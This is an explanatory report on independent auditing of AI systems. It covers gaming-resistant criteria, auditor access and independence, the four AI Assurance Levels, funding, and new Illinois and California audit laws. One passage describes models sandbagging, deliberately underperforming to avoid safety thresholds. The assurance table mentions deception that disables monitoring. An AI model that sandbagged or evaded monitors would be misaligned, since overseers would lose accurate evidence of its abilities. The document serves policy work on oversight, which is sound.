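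### Criteria that are hard to game

Wang and colleagues drew a similar lesson from the White House commitments and recommend that each commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. With that guidance, Anthropic might have known what to publish to earn the point it missed on access to model weights. They also recommend that commitments target particular companies or one layer of the AI supply chain, because a promise about weights makes more sense for a company that trains its own models than for one that mostly uses other companies' models.

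When people have to meet a precise criterion, they tend to work on the criterion instead of the thing it was supposed to measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Larkfield could eliminate its 2.5-point gap by rejecting 12.5% of qualified men too, which wouldn't help any women. A better criterion would limit each group's rejection rate as well as the difference between the rates.

Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping the goals of an audit fixed for the long term and letting auditors revise their methods, because standards can take years to update and AI can change within months. They acknowledge that nobody has yet written detailed, widely accepted criteria for auditing the most capable systems.

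The measurements must also be valid. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure, and ecological validity if its conditions resemble real use. Larkfield's test would lack construct validity if its recruiters wrongly treated career breaks as a sign of poor ability. It would lack ecological validity if real applicants' CVs were much messier than those in the test.

Test results for general-purpose models can also be misleading. A model may have seen the questions in training, or it may sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly to avoid triggering a safety threshold. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without consent. Auditors can also plant "canary" data, distinctive material that helps them check later whether a model was trained on the test.

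### Access without giving away secrets

An auditor can't inspect evidence that the company never kept. Verma and colleagues use "auditability" to mean the features of a system and the process behind it that make an audit possible, such as logs and traceable data. They report that developers often see documentation as optional and too slow for a fast-moving industry. To support its claim, Larkfield would have to keep version 4.2 and its settings even after every customer had moved to version 4.3.

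Brundage and colleagues want auditors of the leading AI companies to see internal risk assessments, incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs, and to interview staff. Companies have good reason to worry about leaks, so auditors might work on company premises, use monitored laptops, or divide the sensitive material among themselves. Software may also help. OpenMined has tested its PySyft framework with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using secure hardware to protect both the developer's and the evaluator's secrets, though so far only on small systems that aren't in commercial use.

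If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as auditors do in other fields. Otherwise a company could get a more favorable report by showing the auditor less.

### Independence and accreditation

To discourage auditors from going easy on clients, Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between auditors and AI companies. They also recommend limits on selling other services to audit clients, and standard contracts that make it harder to shop around for a favourable auditor.

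Strict rules could exclude too many people, since many experts on the most capable systems hold shares in the companies that build them. As a compromise, a recent employee of an AI company could do a narrow technical task under a lead auditor who has no such ties. The lead auditor would sign the findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

Accreditation would help buyers and regulators identify competent auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a scheme with a basic tier covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, which would let the field train newcomers.

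Accredited auditors can still do poor work, so someone has to check them. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. The non-profit would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from auditors who fell short. A second auditor could inspect an audit by repeating it with the same access, much as engineers remeasured pollution in the Gujarat experiment. The non-profit's board would include many people from outside AI and auditing, to keep either industry from capturing it.

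### Publishing results and letting them expire

A useful audit report explains what the auditor left out and why. Brundage and colleagues want the report to state its scope, exclusions, level of assurance, conclusions, reservations, reasoning and recommendations. The company's board would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. The company could correct factual errors in the draft, and its objections would go on record.

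Gerchick and colleagues draw on New York's bias audits to make ten recommendations for audit laws. They argue that such laws should require audits to be preserved, collected in a central repository and presented in standard, accessible formats. These measures would have spared the researchers most of their searching and stopped employers from overwriting old results.

Employers could keep bad results out of a repository by not submitting them. If they had to register each audit before it began, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, outsiders could at least see that a result was missing.

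Wang and colleagues suggest that companies that make voluntary commitments publish a report after about six months on what they did to meet each one. The report should also cover what the company changed because of the commitment. If a company promised to test every release and had already been doing so for years, it could keep the promise without changing anything.

Audit results also need to expire, and how soon should depend on what the auditor checked. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover things that can change daily, such as filters and settings. A certificate would automatically lose its status if an important assumption stopped being true.

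It is hard to decide which changes should invalidate a claim. Larkfield's claim expires if the company changes the cutoff, but a new font on the login page shouldn't affect it. For the most capable AI systems, experts haven't agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference explicit. Their cost estimates are very uncertain. The estimates are for companies that build the most capable systems, so auditing a hiring tool like Larkfield's should cost much less.

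| Level | Time and estimated cost | Access | What an auditor might conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, including its chain of thought, and a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Staff who don't follow written policies; abilities that are hard to draw out; undisclosed systems |
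| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | A partial view of how key systems work, samples of logs, decision records and interviews with staff | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rules for this product | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The full workings of every model, training data, continuous monitoring and any relevant employee | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that disables the monitoring or involves several parties |
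| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, inspections of hardware at short notice and several independent audit teams | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

The assurance level describes how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, not how good the company's safeguards are. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that the safeguards are terrible.

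An AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on what the company says. If the levels applied to Larkfield, an AAL-1 auditor might accept its word that customers use the version the laboratory tested, while an AAL-2 auditor would check. Auditors at both levels can find honest mistakes and sloppy work, but they are less likely to detect deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a general minimum for the most capable AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They also note that AAL-1 work wouldn't count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

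Nobody can yet properly carry out an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit. To rule out a secret training run, an auditor has to account for the developer's computing power. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 30 days, or 3 million chip-days, and its logs cover 2.7 million. The other 300,000 are enough to run 10,000 chips for all 30 days. The auditor would have to find out whether those chips were idle, broken or training an undisclosed model. Reliable accounting is technically hard, and the developer could falsify ordinary logs.

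AAL-3 would also need extensive automated monitoring and someone other than the company to pay the auditor. For AAL-4, auditors would need hardware that can prove what it has run, and they might destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues compare auditing at this level to verifying an arms control treaty. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

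### The argument over who should check

The strongest argument for self-assessment is that the people who built a system know where it is likely to fail. They already have the data and can repeat a test the same afternoon they change the software. An outsider has to learn the system first. Verma and colleagues warn that if an external audit comes after release, repairs may come late and some harm may already have spread. In 2024 NTIA found internal evaluations more mature than independent ones and suitable for many organisations.

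The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, made a similar case more recently when it opposed a California bill on AI auditors. It argued that audit methods are still developing and that the state was creating a class of approved auditors before deciding which uses of AI need an audit or what the audits should examine. It would prefer a law requiring companies with high-risk AI to run risk management programmes and carry out impact assessments. The group has an interest in lighter rules for its members, but its point about the order of these steps is sound, because auditors need criteria to audit against.

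Another argument for keeping reviews inside the company is that employees may be more candid. NTIA based its warning about less rigorous self-examination on comments from the same software trade group and from an insurance association. If Larkfield's engineers expected every internal memo to appear in a newspaper, they might write fewer memos or avoid looking for problems they would have to report.

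That is mainly an objection to publishing internal reviews. Larkfield could keep its memos private and still let an auditor run a separate test and publish the result. Staff may still be guarded with a confidential auditor, especially if they fear the audit report could end up in court. But NTIA relied on companies' predictions, not on measurements of what happened when outsiders gained access. Candour also does little good if managers ignore the findings, and NTIA noted that the effect of internal evaluations depends on how much management cares.

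Advocates of audits argue that a manager whose bonus depends on a launch has a conflict of interest and shouldn't be the only judge of whether the product is ready. NTIA points out that independent evaluations have proved necessary in other fields. Brundage and colleagues add that when a company says nothing about how it protects its model weights, an auditor could examine the protections confidentially and publish a conclusion without revealing details that would help someone steal the weights.

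Some sceptics distrust the audits more than they distrust the companies. Gerchick and colleagues describe concerns about "audit washing", in which a company uses a weak audit to make itself look trustworthy, about companies gaining undue influence over their auditors, and about "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or model that gives the best figures. A bad audit could leave the public worse off than no audit, because people tend to discount a company's praise for its own product but may believe an independent auditor who declares that it "passed". One auditor in New York did so without demographic data for most applicants.

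Brundage and colleagues also worry that audits will become a checkbox exercise, and point to rubber-stamping by financial auditors before the 2008 crisis. They propose accreditation, oversight and different ways of paying auditors. The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that such remedies can work, at least where a second person can repeat the measurement. New York's experience suggests that requiring audits without these remedies provides little assurance, despite the many documents it produces.

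Companies can combine the two methods. Larkfield's engineers could test every release, and an auditor could repeat a few of those tests each year without telling them in advance which ones. The company would still benefit from the engineers' speed and knowledge of the system, and the engineers would have a reason to report every test honestly.

### Cost, confidentiality and who pays

| Option | Cost | Who sees confidential material | Who pays |
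|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Mainly staff time | Only the company | The company |
| Audit by a firm the company hires | At a leading developer, roughly $300,000 to over $1 million for AAL-1 or AAL-2 | The auditor, under restrictions | The company |
| Audit that someone else pays for | The same, plus the cost of running the scheme | The auditor, and perhaps the insurer or regulator | Insurers, business customers, or companies through a levy |
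| Government evaluation | The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year for all its work | Officials | Taxpayers |
| Testing by outsiders without special access | Varies widely | Nobody | Researchers and their funders |

Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers. A $1 million audit would be 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that earns $500 million. The same audit could be a serious burden for a start-up, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some small companies might give up on a product if they had to pay for even a basic audit.

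Changing who pays for audits would be harder. Brundage and colleagues see promise in insurers, which lose money if they underestimate a risk and so want accurate audits. But insurers care most about harms that lead to claims. A woman wrongly rejected by Larkfield's software may never learn why, and if she doesn't sue, the insurer loses nothing.

A levy would avoid that problem. A developer with $10 billion in revenue that paid 0.1% into a common fund would contribute $10 million, enough for ten audits at $1 million each. Someone would still have to run the fund fairly and choose the auditors. Brundage and colleagues endorsed no particular model because there was little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but they wanted progress on replacing direct payment by the end of 2026. The main state laws passed that year still let the company pay its auditor.

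### New state laws

Illinois has gone furthest by requiring annual audits of the largest AI developers under SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe Illinois as the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on such companies, after California and New York. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three laws very similar, except that only Illinois requires audits.

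The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed text (a version from before final passage), applies the audit rule to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer can restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to work on site.

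The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess internal controls and explain the audit's methods. The lead auditor must sign it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows. The text also prohibits materially false statements about how the developer carries out its safety framework, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

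These rules meet several of the standards above, but the developer writes much of what it is audited against. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audits confirm that companies comply with their own standards. The developer's framework has to cover certain subjects, such as how it identifies dangerous abilities, but the rules don't set a maximum acceptable level of risk, or a minimum length or assurance level for the audit. The rules also cover only catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so an auditor wouldn't look at bias in hiring.

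California has started by regulating auditors. Under a law signed on 9 September (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), a state agency must develop criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", and must also write procedures for suspending them. These organisations may charge market rates but can't tie their fees to the results. Companies don't have to use them. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed one of the standards identified under the law is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. The Business Software Alliance feared that this would push companies into getting audits to protect themselves in court, though supporters of audits might see that as a benefit.

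A companion law creates a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove offenders. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version is much weaker and bars them from seeking or accepting one only while taking part in the audit. The state agency estimated that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

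OpenAI welcomed the two laws as a step in the right direction, CIO Dive reports, although its trade group had opposed SB 813. The company said it would prefer the federal government to require independent technical assessments.

Two other states are moving more cautiously. Fathom (2026), which promotes independent verification organisations, reports that Virginia passed a law in April directing a state commission to study them. It also reports that Connecticut's legislature then approved a voluntary pilot in which such organisations would assess whether AI products meet safety standards set by the state.

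The audits these laws require haven't begun, so it is too early to tell whether independent verification under them works. These states will more likely spend 2027 writing rules than auditing, since Illinois's requirement starts in 2028 and California's register opens by 2029, although one analyst told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Audits under the White House accord could come sooner.

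The first Illinois reports could let researchers count how often developers' public statements about following their safety frameworks disagree with the findings of auditors who had inside access and checked them against the same frameworks. Researchers currently lack this evidence. The reports will cover few companies, and those companies will have chosen and paid their own auditors, so it would be worth having a second auditor repeat some of the work.
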